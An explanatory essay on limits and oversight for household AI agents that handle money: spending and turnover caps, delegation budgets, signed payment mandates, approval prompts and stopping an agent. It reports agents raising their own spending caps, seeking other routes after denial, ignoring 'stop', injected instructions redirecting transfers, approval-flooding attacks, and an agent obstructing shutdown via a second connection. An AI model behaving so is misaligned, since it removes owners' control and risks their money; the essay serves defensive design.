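A list of approved recipients protects against forged invoices, and a list of approved assets can keep the agent from trading options or shares in tiny companies. A strict recipient list would also block legitimate new recipients, such as a new plumber, so AESP has a separate check that requires the owner to approve the first payment to any new recipient.

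A position limit caps the percentage of the account in any one investment. With a 10 per cent limit, the agent in the earlier example could have bought only $1,000 of the fraudster's overpriced shares, and the household would have lost $500 instead of $5,000. The limit should block purchases that would exceed it but not force sales. Otherwise the agent would have to sell part of a holding just because its price had risen.

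A daily-loss halt stops the agent from trading once the account has fallen by a set amount. It works even if nobody knows what went wrong, which makes it useful against failures nobody foresaw. But it doesn't limit losses on shares the account already holds. If those shares drop 8 per cent overnight, a halt set at 3 per cent prevents further trading but doesn't reduce that loss.

An expiry date ends permissions the owner has forgotten about. If the household lets its agent trade for three months, the agent loses access after that even if nobody remembers to disconnect it.

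### Twenty round trips in a day

A spending cap does not limit sales, because it applies only to money going out. If the household gave its agent access to the older shares with a spending cap of $500 a day, the agent could still sell all $40,000 of them in one morning. That would realise the whole $15,000 gain, and the household would owe $2,250 in tax at the 15 per cent rate assumed earlier. A separate cap of $4,000 a month on sales would limit the first month's gain to $1,500 and the tax to $225. The household itself could still sell faster, since the cap would apply only to the agent.

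An agent can also lose money by buying and selling repeatedly. Suppose it converts the whole $10,000 into cryptocurrency and back 20 times in one day. Each of the 40 trades costs 0.1 per cent of the remaining balance, for a total of about $392. A cap on payments would not prevent this loss, because no money leaves the account except the trading costs.

The table shows what several limits would do if prices stayed the same all day.

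| Limit | Setting | Effect on the 20 round trips |
|---|---|---|
| Payments out of the account | $500 a day | None |
| Size of each order | $1,000 | The agent splits each trade into about ten orders, at the same total cost |
| Position limit | 20 per cent in one asset | The agent spreads each purchase over five assets |
| Daily-loss halt | $500 | None, because the loss is only $392 |
| Daily-loss halt | $300 | Stops the agent after 31 trades |
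| Turnover cap | $10,000 of purchases a day | Stops the agent after one round trip, which costs about $20 |

The turnover cap takes effect first because it limits the amount traded, and the cost depends on that amount. The 40 trades add up to about $392,000, or 39 times the balance. A daily-loss halt is less reliable here because it depends on the account's overall result. If prices rose by 4 per cent that day, the gain would offset the whole cost, and even the $300 halt might not take effect.

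How a broker counts trades toward the cap matters as much as the cap's size. If the broker subtracts sales from purchases, each round trip adds roughly zero to the total, and the cap never takes effect. The cap in the table counts every purchase and ignores sales. It still limits an agent that starts with cash to one round trip, because the agent can't sell what it hasn't bought, but it never prevents the agent from selling an investment it holds.

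Agents need monthly limits as well as daily ones. An agent that makes one round trip a day for 20 trading days spends about $400, the same as one that makes 20 in a day. An agent that loses just under $300 a day never triggers the $300 halt but could lose nearly $6,000 in 20 days. A minimum balance, another of AESP's checks, could stop the agent for good when the account falls to, say, $9,000.

The example somewhat overstates the cost of trading shares. Trading a large company's shares without commission may cost closer to 0.01 per cent, which would bring the day's cost down to about $40. In an American account that can't borrow, the proceeds of a sale also take a business day to settle, and brokers usually restrict customers who keep trading with unsettled money. Cryptocurrency trading has no such restriction and continues through the night.

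### Adding up what the agent has done

A cap on each action doesn't limit the total, as the twenty purchases of $499 showed. To limit the total, a broker has to keep track of how much the agent has spent. If the agent has already spent *S* and the budget is *B*, the broker should accept a new payment of *a* only if *S* + *a* ≤ *B*, and then add *a* to *S*.

The running total of spending has to be up to date before the next payment. If a household's agent has $400 left and submits two $300 payments at once, and the bank checks both before recording either, both will pass and the agent will overspend by $200. AESP's software sets money aside for payments still in progress. FINRA's *Market Access Controls* describes a similar mistake at a brokerage firm, whose system blocked further trading only after letting a customer enter one more order, which breached the customer's credit limit.

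An agent may also ask other agents to help. If the household's agent has a budget of $500 and gives each of three helpers a new budget of $500, together they can spend $2,000.

### Budgets that can only shrink

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes a delegation budget, a set of six ceilings that software outside the language model sets when a task starts. The ceilings limit how many times agents may pass on authority, how much harm they could do, how many irreversible actions they may take, how sensitive the data may be, how far they may combine actions in different areas, and how much they may spend on computing. To measure possible harm, the software gives each account or other resource a score between 0 and 1 and counts the scores against the harm ceiling.

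Suppose a household's agent may make two transfers. It makes one and asks a helper to pay the remaining bills. The first transfer counts toward the helper's limit, so the helper can make only one more. In one of Muruaga's tests, the software blocked an attempt to make three transfers when the limit was two.

The agent can give its helper a lower ceiling but not a higher one. If the agent has a ceiling of B and has used U, the helper's ceiling B′ is at most B and its starting count U′ is at least U. So B′ − U′ ≤ B − U, and the helper never has more left than the agent that appointed it. If authority could grow when passed on, an agent that had reached its limit, or an attacker who had taken it over, could appoint a helper with a new budget and carry on.

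The proof compares each helper with the agent above it, so it doesn't by itself limit what two helpers can spend together. If the agent has $300 left and appoints two helpers that each inherit a $300 limit, they could spend $600 in total unless both draw on one shared balance.

Muruaga's design also lets the owner ban combinations of actions that are harmless separately, such as reading private documents and then emailing a stranger. To test the worst case, he inserted the attacker's request directly into the agent's actions after its first legitimate step. In a simulated bank, attempts to send money to the attacker succeeded 75 per cent of the time without the protection and never with it, because of the banned combinations rather than the budget.

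The protection also blocked useful work. In the banking tests, the agent completed 58.8 per cent of tasks with it and 68.8 per cent without it, even though a simulated owner was available to approve actions.

The system treats a $5,000 transfer like a $50 one, so the household would still need dollar caps. In another set of tests, about 60 per cent of attacks aimed at direct harm still worked because they needed only one permitted action. The budget also resets each session, so an agent that opened a new session every morning could make 60 transfers in a month without breaking the limit of two per session. All the tests used artificial tasks, and Muruaga designed some of the attacks himself, so the results show that the mechanism can work but not how often it would fail in a real household.

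### Checks before a trade

*An Emerging Retail Portfolio Management Application* (Pishehvar, 2026) describes an app that applies several of these limits to a model's stock trades before they reach the broker. The customer enters a goal in ordinary language, such as saving for a house, and the model recommends trades, which the customer must confirm one by one. Before it creates an order, the app checks the order's size, the proportion of the account in any one company, the day's losses, and how fast the model is reinvesting spare cash.

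The default cap of $5,000 per order would be much too high for the household's agent, since two orders could use up its $10,000 account. A cap of $500 would suit it better. Of the four limits, the one on reinvesting cash is the closest to a turnover cap, because an agent that repeatedly buys and sells has to keep reinvesting the money from its sales.

A second AI system, built on a language model, reviews each recommendation and can look up news, company earnings dates and recent prices. It can flag a trade for the customer or change a "buy" or "sell" to "hold", but it can't suggest a trade, turn a purchase into a sale or relax any of the four limits. The reviewer must block the trade if the price has moved by at least 10 per cent in ten days, or if the company is due to report earnings within two trading days. A smaller price move of at least 6 per cent leads to a warning. Ordinary code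 recalculates the price move and overrules the reviewer if the reviewer has put it in the wrong category.

This arrangement keeps a mistaken or manipulated reviewer from starting a trade, but blocking a trade can also lose money. For example, the reviewer might block a sale after the household's $10,000 of shares has fallen by 10 per cent, to $9,000. If the shares then fall another 20 per cent, to $7,200, the block has cost the household $1,800. The household should therefore be able to sell through the broker without the reviewer's consent.

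Pishehvar calls the reviewer "fail-safe" because the app continues with its original recommendations if the reviewer stops working. That protects customers from extra trades, but it also lets through trades the reviewer would have blocked. In the paper's example, the reviewer's news and earnings tools had failed. It disclosed the failures but relied on prices alone, so it could have missed an earnings report due the next day. Muruaga's system instead refuses any action for which it lacks the necessary information. Refusal is usually safer for purchases, but for sales the better choice depends on whether the owner is available to take over.

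The app has traded only with simulated money and has had no real customers. During its development, a component that was supposed to feed news to the trading model remained inactive for two release cycles because the software never called it. Pishehvar noticed only after unusual computer activity led him to check what was running. A spending limit could likewise appear in an app's settings without the software ever applying it.

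### What a signed purchase mandate proves

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets an owner set shopping limits in a digitally signed document called a mandate. Google announced the protocol in September 2025 with support from more than 60 companies, including Mastercard and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. Google has since donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops sign-in standards. Despite the companies' support, Mao and colleagues found no widely adopted reference implementation in early 2026.

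AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two kinds of mandate. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers how much it may pay and goes to the credential provider, the company (such as a digital wallet provider) that supplies the payment details. If the owner is present, they sign "closed" mandates for one exact purchase. If not, they sign "open" mandates that set conditions for a purchase the agent will choose later.

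Suppose the household wants a new filter for the heat pump. The agent drafts open mandates that allow it to buy one of two suitable filters from either of two shops for at most $60. A screen that doesn't use a language model shows the owner the terms, and the owner signs with a fingerprint. The agent finds a filter for $54, and the shop returns a signed statement of the item and price. The agent then signs closed mandates for that purchase with its own digital key. The open mandates specify this key, so another agent could not use a stolen copy.

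The credential provider checks the signatures, the price and the shop before it releases a payment token. The shop checks that the order is the one it issued, that the filter is on the owner's list and that the owner has approved the shop. If the filter costs $62, the credential provider must refuse to release the token. These checks must run in ordinary code even if the shop uses an AI agent to talk to customers, so the $60 ceiling is a hard limit as long as everyone follows the protocol.

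AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* also covers repeat purchases. An owner can allow one payment a month, up to twelve times, within a total budget. Somebody has to keep the running total, since no single mandate contains it. The documentation recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish the task, and the sample mandates last an hour.

One of the protocol's protections depends on the agent's cooperation. The agent must not present a second open mandate until it learns that the first attempt failed, a rule meant to stop it from approving several purchases with the same mandate. But AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker, so the credential provider should also refuse to accept a single-purchase mandate twice. Otherwise the household could be charged $108 for two filters.

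Confusing cents with dollars could undermine a mandate's spending limit. The documentation defines the maximum price as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples gives it as 100.50, which looks like dollars. In another example, 20000 stands for $200. Software that read this as dollars would allow the agent to spend $20,000.

AP2's promise of "non-repudiable proof of intent" is too strong. A valid signature shows that whoever held the key approved certain terms and that nobody has changed them since, but not that the owner understood them or that the filter fits the heat pump. Because the agent drafts the mandate, a planted email could lead it to propose an unnecessary subscription, and if the owner signed without reading carefully, every later check would pass. The protocol also allows the agent's provider to sign with its own key, in which case the signature shows only that the provider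 claims to have the owner's consent.

### What professional traders' brokers must check

Automated trading without effective limits can lose large sums quickly. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, had new software on seven of its eight servers. The eighth ran old code that sent millions of orders in about 45 minutes while handling 212 customer orders. Knight lost more than $460 million. The account that accumulated the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to any automatic control.

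In October 2013, Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle charges that it had broken the Market Access Rule, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had adopted the rule in 2010, so it was already in force when Knight lost the money. A rule that requires limits helps only if the firm connects them to its trading system.

The rule covers brokers with direct access to an exchange or similar trading system. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains that these brokers must reject orders that would take a customer past a pre-set credit limit. They must also reject orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate other orders. The controls apply to orders placed by both people and computers. The broker must review the controls every year, and its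 chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), the original proposal for the rule, explicitly includes ordinary orders that a broker places for its customers, not just orders from professionals. An order from the household's agent should therefore go through the rule's checks if it reaches an exchange through such a broker, though some of those checks would do little for the household.

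| Required control | Effect on the household's agent |
|---|---|
| Credit limit for each customer | May apply to the household's broker as a whole |
| Price and size checks | Could stop a purchase at twice the normal price |
| Check for duplicate orders | Could stop an accidental repeat, but not a strategy of constant trading |
| Access for authorised persons only | Little help if the owner has authorised the agent |

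The first row depends on how the household's broker reaches the market. If it sends every order through a second broker, the rule applies only to the second. The second broker's customer is then the first broker, not the household, and a credit limit set for a company with thousands of clients won't stop a $10,000 mistake. The second broker may ask for assurances that the first one limits its own customers, but SEC staff describe this as optional.

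The price check is probably the most useful to the household, because it could have stopped the agent from buying the fraudster's $1 shares at $2. But the broker chooses how large a price difference to allow, and a tiny company's share price can move a lot in a normal day. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* reports that some firms set unreasonable credit or daily limits for institutional customers and that others let outside trading systems set limits for them.

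The 20 round trips would probably pass all these checks if the agent made them with shares, because each order could be small, sensibly priced and different from the last. The rule protects brokers and markets from losses they can't absorb, and a customer who slowly wastes $10,000 doesn't threaten either. It also doesn't cover futures or cryptocurrency that doesn't count as a security, though some brokers now let agents trade both.

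### Limits the agent cannot change

Agents can raise their own spending caps, and nine of ten models did so at least once in tests by Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026), in *I-HITL*. The Market Access Rule guards against the equivalent risk in professional trading by requiring brokers to keep direct and exclusive control of their limits. A trading firm can't raise its own credit limit during the day or supply the software that enforces it. With a household agent, the owner should be able to change the limits but the agent should not.

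The same protection has to cover the spending records that the limits rely on. Otherwise, an agent that can't raise a $500 cap could get around it by resetting its recorded spending to zero. AESP keeps the rules and the running totals in storage that the agent's software can't alter, and accepts new rules only with the owner's signature. Wang acknowledges that the protection fails if the agent can reach the signing software directly. The paper sets a target of blocking at least 90 per cent of unauthorised payments while stopping or questioning no more than 5 per cent of legitimate ones, but it presents this as a hypothesis to test.

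Lowering a limit can be easy, because a mistake will usually only inconvenience the owner. Raising one should require something the agent can't use, such as a fingerprint on a phone it has no access to. If several people share the account, each could have the power to lower a limit but need another's agreement to raise it, as with the car's charging floor.

If the broker doesn't offer a turnover cap, the household can put $2,000 in the agent account instead of $10,000 and add more by hand. Twenty round trips would then cost about $78 instead of $392. Telling the agent to trade less may also help, but that is still a soft limit.

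Before relying on a limit, the household can test it by setting the cap at $5 and telling the agent to place a $6 order. If the broker rejects the order, the limit works for orders of that kind. If the agent refuses to send the order, the household learns only that the agent obeyed the cap that time.

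## Does asking the owner to approve each action keep the owner in control?

Approval lets the owner stop a harmful action before it happens. An owner who knows that no plumber has visited can refuse a forged $450 bill that a $500 spending cap would let through. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* points out that blocking a dangerous action works whether the agent was overeager, mistaken, misled by a planted instruction or pursuing a goal of its own.

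Asking the owner to approve each action keeps the owner in control only if the owner sees the action the agent will actually take, understands its effects, has time to think about it, and can refuse without a penalty.

### What the owner has to see

An agent that writes its own approval requests can describe an action wrongly. Even an accurate request may be useless if it gives only the technical command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents working on people's files, and 31 of the reports involved prompts that showed the command but not what it would do. It is safer for the broker or bank to write the request from the order it has received. The approval should then cover only that order. If the owner approves a purchase of 16 Ford shares and the agent changes the number to 160, the broker should ask again.

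Seeing the exact order may still not give the owner enough information. Suppose the household lets its agent sell the older shares with approval, and the agent asks four times in a month to sell $4,000 of them. Every request looks the same, but the fourth brings the month's taxable gain to $6,000 and the tax, at the 15 per cent rate assumed earlier, to $900. The owner needs to see those totals next to the order.

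*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such information helps. In its main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent then asks to send a file to an approved recipient without disclosing that it has filled the file with the raw invoices. In the test, 80 volunteers each received 12 requests, half of them unsafe, on one of four screens.

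| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

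Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. The last step, which only reorganised them, lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but the uncertainty range was from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The statement also has to be correct, and in a separate test, the software that traces where a file's contents came from detected 89.2 per cent of violations. An owner would get no useful statement about the violations it missed.

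### Time to think and freedom to refuse

At 33 seconds each, 40 requests a day would take the owner 22 minutes. Few people will spend that long checking an agent meant to save them time, so most will answer faster and read less.

Refusing can also take more effort than approving. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. An approval screen that accepts "yes" with one tap but requires an explanation for "no" therefore favours "yes". According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software workers, agents are also designed to look for another route after a user denies permission. A household that refuses a $600 payment might then have to refuse two requests for $300. A refusal should apply to any payment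 for the same purpose and last for a set time.

### What people do when an agent keeps asking

The best published figures on everyday use come from programmers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and 62 per cent of users have at some point bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. An Anthropic study covered in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* found that even new users approved everything automatically in about a fifth of sessions, and that experienced users gave the agent more freedom.

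Most of the commands were probably harmless, so an approval rate of 97 per cent doesn't prove that people have stopped reading them. The same users reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans, which suggests they pay attention when a question seems worth it.

Anthropic's experiment is better evidence of inattention. A research company paid 1,053 testers to do coding tasks and, partway through, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic ran the test to justify replacing these prompts with its own automated check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers also had less at stake than people working on their own projects. Even so, approval fatigue explains only a small part of the failure, because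 about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even at the start of a session, before repetition made them much worse.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied people more like the hypothetical household. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, including email, travel and purchases. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to decide on all 18 actions approved 40 per cent of those seven. About a third let the agent add $12 of travel insurance, and the same number let it read recent bank transactions. Not every approval was a mistake. For example, 30 of 34 people let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, and some may have been glad of the call. Excluding that call, the approval rate falls to 32 per cent.

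A second group in the study saw only ten approval requests, because a model had already allowed eight harmless actions. They still approved 46 per cent of the seven unrequested actions. The two groups differed in other ways, but the result does not support the idea that people judge better just because they get fewer requests.

The share of unsafe requests may explain why the results differ so much. Half the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were unsafe, as were seven of 18 in Yan's. Anthropic's testers met only one dangerous command in a whole session, and nearly all missed it. Unsafe requests should be rarer still at home, so an owner could easily do worse than the people in the first two studies. Owners may not realise this. Yan's participants reported a strong sense of control under every design, including the one that let the most unrequested actions through.

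People also defer to advice because a computer gave it. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites research by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which people relied less on an AI system's recommendation if they had to make their own decision first, though they preferred designs that let them skip that step. Nobody would make their own decision first for 40 purchases a day, but once a month the household could write down which shares in the agent account it would sell before reading the agent's proposal.

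Users find it even harder to notice when an outsider has turned an agent against them. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked with such agents, and fewer than one in ten noticed. Warnings often made people trust the agent more, apparently because they took the warnings as a sign of openness. The researchers recommend warnings that interrupt the work and are easy to check.

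### Forty requests a day or four

Asking the owner to approve fewer actions can let fewer harmful ones through. Suppose a household's agent asks for approval 40 times a day, one request in 200 is harmful, and the owner catches half of the harmful ones. The agent makes 0.2 harmful requests a day and the owner approves 0.1 of them, or one every ten days. Now suppose the owner reviews only the four riskiest requests each day and the rest go ahead automatically. Those four include 80 per cent of the harmful requests, and the owner, with fewer to read, catches 90 per cent of those. The owner then approves 0.016 harmful requests a day and another 0.04 go ahead unreviewed, which makes 0.056 a day, or about one every 18 days.

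If *h* is the number of harmful requests a day, *s* the share of them that the owner sees and *c* the share of those that the owner catches, then *h*(1 − *sc*) get through each day. Showing the owner fewer requests is better only if *sc* is higher than the owner's catch rate when asked about everything. Here *sc* is 0.72 and that catch rate is 0.5. The comparison depends on the other two assumptions and not on the figure of one in 200, because halving that figure would double both intervals.

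| If the owner sees only four requests and | One slips through about every |
|---|---|
| they contain 80% of the harmful ones and the owner catches 90% | 18 days |
| they contain only 60% | 11 days |
| the owner still catches only half | 8 days |
| the owner catches 76%, as with Hossain and colleagues' best screen | 13 days |
| the owner catches all of them | 25 days |

The third row is worse than asking about everything. Asking about fewer actions would also have no advantage at the catch rates of Anthropic's testers, who caught 13.6 per cent overall and about 17 per cent early in a session. If the household were asked about 80 per cent of the harmful actions and caught 17 per cent of those, it would stop 13.6 per cent, the same as if it were asked about everything. With either method, a harmful action would get through about every six days. None of these experiments measured a catch rate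 as high as 90 per cent in people. To get near it, the household would need clearer requests as well as fewer of them. It may also help that one in 25 of its requests would be harmful, instead of one in 200.

Counting every harmful action equally understates the benefit of the selective method, because the riskiest requests usually involve the most money. If a harmful request among the four riskiest costs $200 on average and any other harmful request costs $10, the expected loss falls by 78 per cent, from $16.20 a day to $3.60, while the number of harmful actions falls by only 44 per cent.

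Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 requests and then tires. In the test, 57 per cent of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw all 125 actions, and 42 per cent when the reviewer saw only the riskiest 64 per cent. The household could review a much smaller share of its agent's actions, because Turan deliberately made two-thirds of the test actions risky. The result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and the simulated reviewer starts out far more reliable than Anthropic's testers were.

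Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones to wear the reviewer out. When the system requested approval for 88 per cent of routine actions, 50 harmless actions were enough to get the malicious one approved 40 per cent of the time. When it requested approval for 26 per cent, the attack failed until the attacker used about 100 harmless actions. A sudden flood of approval requests is therefore a reason to pause the agent.

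### Which actions should wait

Approval by risk means that the agent takes routine actions on its own and waits for the owner to approve others. An action should wait if it pays someone new, involves a large sum, can't be undone, or changes what the agent is allowed to do.

| Feature | Goes ahead | Waits for the owner |
|---|---|---|
| New recipient | The usual electricity bill | The first payment to a plumber |
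| Large sum | A purchase under $50, up to $150 a day in total | A purchase of $600 |
| Can't be undone | Moving the car's charging to cheaper hours | A non-refundable ticket or a cryptocurrency transfer |
| The agent's own permissions | Giving up access it no longer needs | Raising its spending cap or turning off approval |

Anthropic sorts its coding agent's actions in a similar way. The agent can read files without approval. It can also edit files within the project without approval, because the user can review those edits and restore earlier versions. A second model checks most other actions. The default rules block actions that cause irreversible loss, send data to a service the user never named, or change the agent's permission settings.

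The household's protection depends on who sorts the actions into routine and risky. An agent that sorts its own actions can call a risky one routine, and a separate model makes mistakes too. In an early test on 52 real cases where the coding agent had gone too far, Anthropic's checking model missed 17 per cent. In most of those misses, it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. When Yan used a model to sort agents' tools by what they could do, a rule against one kind of action failed to stop 14 per cent of the tools it should have covered. A bank can enforce rules about payment size and new recipients as hard limits, because it can check both without a model. But a rule about irreversible actions requires someone to list them in advance, and the list will never be complete.

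Owners don't always get to choose such rules. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that when commercial agents offer an alternative to constant prompts, it is often an automated reviewer that users have little or no control over. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that an automated check would become the default in most Claude apps on several of its plans. A household that has connected Claude to a broker and expects to approve each trade should check both this setting and the broker's. The safety figures Anthropic published with the change are for coding.

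Writing rules in advance helps only if the rules decide what the agent may do without referring the decision back to the owner. A third group in Yan's study could set "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Participants had manually approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. "Never" would have been the better choice for private data in that test, because no task required any, but only ten of the 35 participants chose it.

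Software could instead learn the rules from what the owner approves, but *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to get work done. If the owner approves five payments to the same grocer, the app might suggest a rule allowing payments of up to $80 a week to that grocer. The rule should take effect only when the owner confirms it.

### Waiting periods, daily summaries and a second person

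A delay gives the owner time to notice a mistake. For actions that can be undone, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel. Treating silence as consent is reasonable for a change to the charging schedule, but an irreversible action should go ahead only if the owner approves it. For example, the household's bank might hold a first payment of more than $500 for 24 hours, then cancel it unless the owner has approved it. The wait also gives the owner time to phone the plumber and check the account number, and a fraudster can no longer rely on urgency.

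Delays suit payments better than trades. If shares are falling, waiting a day to sell could cost more than the mistake the delay was meant to prevent. A delay should never apply to an action that returns something to its safe state, such as turning the heating back on.

A daily summary can cover the routine actions that nobody approved. It can't prevent errors, but it helps the owner notice them while they can still be reversed. In the example above, if the summary let the household find and undo half of the harmful actions it never saw, one harmful action would remain uncorrected about every 28 days instead of every 18. The bank and the devices should supply the records for the summary, because an agent that has made a mistake or followed a planted instruction may leave that action out. Totals are easier to check than a list of 36 actions, particularly if the summary shows the usual amount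 beside them, such as $140 on groceries in a week when the household normally spends $90. Pishehvar's trading app also uses its daily email to remind customers of trades still waiting for an answer.

Some owners need somebody else to check as well. An elderly father with memory problems might let an agent pay his bills on condition that his daughter also approves payments to new recipients. Suppose he sees the four riskiest requests each day and catches only 30 per cent of the harmful ones. One gets through about every seven days. If his daughter catches 90 per cent of those he misses, the interval rises to about 20 days. This assumes that she reads the requests carefully instead of trusting that her father has, which may be optimistic when two people share a task.

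The second person also gains power over the first, so the daughter should be able to refuse a payment but not start one, and she should see only the requests that need her consent, not everything her father buys. He should choose her himself, while he is well enough. If she can't be reached, his heating and regular bills should carry on as normal.

### Does approval defeat the purpose of an agent?

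Critics of approval object that an owner who has to check everything might as well do the work. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) quotes a participant who said that if every step needed checking, "I'd rather do it myself". But people don't want to be left out entirely. When 48 people supervised agents that made mistakes, 81 per cent preferred a few well-placed checks during the task to a single check at the end. Tasks with checks along the way also took 13.5 per cent less time, because people caught errors before the agent built on them. The researchers placed the checks where they would save the most time, so their method suits work that can be redone but gives no special protection to a payment that can't be recovered.

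A more serious complaint is that approval shifts blame to the owner. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that users bear almost all the burden of overseeing agents but have virtually none of the tools they need to do it well. They add that people get worse at judging work they no longer do. A household that has left its share trading to an agent for two years may be less able to spot a bad trade than when it started. Yet the company will have a record of the owner approving every trade. Whatever its legal effect, that approval is weak evidence that the owner understood the trade, since most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command.

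Requiring approval only for actions that can't be undone answers most of the first objection. Four requests a day at 33 seconds each take just over two minutes, and the agent does the rest of the work alone. Anthropic, which has replaced most of its prompts, still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live computer systems themselves. Limiting approval in this way only partly answers the complaint about blame. An owner can then reasonably be expected to review carefully, but only if the company writes requests that an ordinary person can understand. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should show whether the user could recover from an action, which would at least let the owner know when to slow down.

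Some losses would still occur without a request for approval. The 20 round trips in a day, for example, would never trigger one because no single trade looks irreversible. The household therefore still needs the turnover cap.

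## What happens when the owner tells the agent to stop?

An owner can prevent an action by refusing to approve it, but if they change their mind after the agent has started, they have to stop it. A complete stop has four steps: the agent halts, the owner revokes its access, the owner cancels any orders and tasks the agent left behind, and the accounts and devices reach a safe state.

### What each step leaves undone

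Suppose the household discovers at 9.22 a.m. in New York, eight minutes before the stock market opens, that its agent has misunderstood an instruction. The agent bought $600 of shares the day before. Overnight it placed two more orders for the opening, one for 20 shares of a Nasdaq-listed company and the other for $200 of another company's shares, including a fraction of a share. It also set up an automation in the home platform that sells power from the car every evening.

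The agent halts when its harness stops carrying out the model's requests. Typing "stop" into the chat may not halt it, as the Meta employee found when her agent kept deleting her email. Closing the app may not work either if the agent runs on the AI company's servers. The agent keeps its permissions even after it halts completely, so it can trade again if somebody restarts it or a scheduled run begins.

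Revoking access removes the agent's permission to trade. At Robinhood this takes one tap and doesn't require the agent's cooperation. Some access tokens may remain valid for a while afterwards, and the agent keeps its separate connections to email and the house. The agent also loses Robinhood's tool for cancelling orders, so the household has to cancel the two orders itself. That is a reasonable tradeoff, since an agent that has just misread one instruction might also misread a request to clean up.

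Both orders are still in place. As Robinhood warned its testers, disabling the agent does not cancel or reverse an order the broker has already received. The household can find the pending orders in its account history.

According to Robinhood's *Cancel or replace an order*, a customer has until 9.25 to cancel an order for a Nasdaq share before the opening, but only until 9.20 to cancel a fractional order placed outside trading hours. At 9.22, the household can therefore stop the purchase of 20 shares but not the fractional purchase of $200. If trading in the share is halted after a fractional order has gone to the market, the customer can't cancel the order, and it goes through when trading resumes. Exchanges often halt trading because of major news, so the price may be very different by then.

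The household also has to delete the automation. It should check the home platform's own list of automations, since an agent can lose track of what it has set up, as Lobstar Wilde lost track of its tokens.

| Completed step | What remains |
|---|---|
| The agent has halted | Its permissions, both orders and the automation |
| The broker has revoked its access | Both orders, the automation, and the agent's access to email and the house |
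| The household has cancelled what it can | The $200 purchase, the $600 of shares, and the agent's other access |
| The account and devices are in a safe state | $800 of shares, which the household can keep or sell |

To reach the last row, the household also has to disconnect the agent from email and the house. The devices then follow their own schedules and limits. A safe state for the brokerage account is harder to define. The account should have no open orders and no borrowed money, but stopping the agent should not automatically sell everything in it. If the agent managed the older shares, an automatic sale would trigger the $2,250 tax bill on the whole gain.

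Stopping halfway through a task can also cause harm. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an agent that has begun constructing a building. If it abandons its heavy machinery at once, it may endanger people nearby, but if it first dismantles what it has built, part of the agent must keep running for hours or days. A milder version of the problem arises when an agent is stopped after selling $4,000 of one fund but before buying another, which leaves the household with cash it had meant to keep invested. The broker should show the unfinished task to the owner and let the owner decide, because completing it automatically would mean trusting the plan that the owner has just interrupted.

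The agent's memory may also remain after the owner stops it. In the employee test, Robinhood's agent kept a memory of the tester's account and past conversations, stored partly on the model supplier's systems, and this memory influenced what it did later. Testers could inspect or correct the memory by asking the agent. That is a weak check if the memory contains a planted instruction, and a household that reconnects the agent without clearing its memory may have the same problem again.

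A household can rehearse stopping its agent at almost no cost. It can have the agent place an order to buy one share at no more than half the market price, which is very unlikely to go through, then disconnect the agent and check whether the order is still open. At Robinhood, the order should still be open, and the household can practise cancelling it.

### Why an agent might avoid being stopped

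An agent with enough access could obstruct a stop, for example by creating a second connection in advance. Soares and colleagues argue that for almost any goal, an agent that tries to achieve as much of it as possible will do better if it keeps running. An agent could therefore have a reason to obstruct a stop even without a survival instinct.

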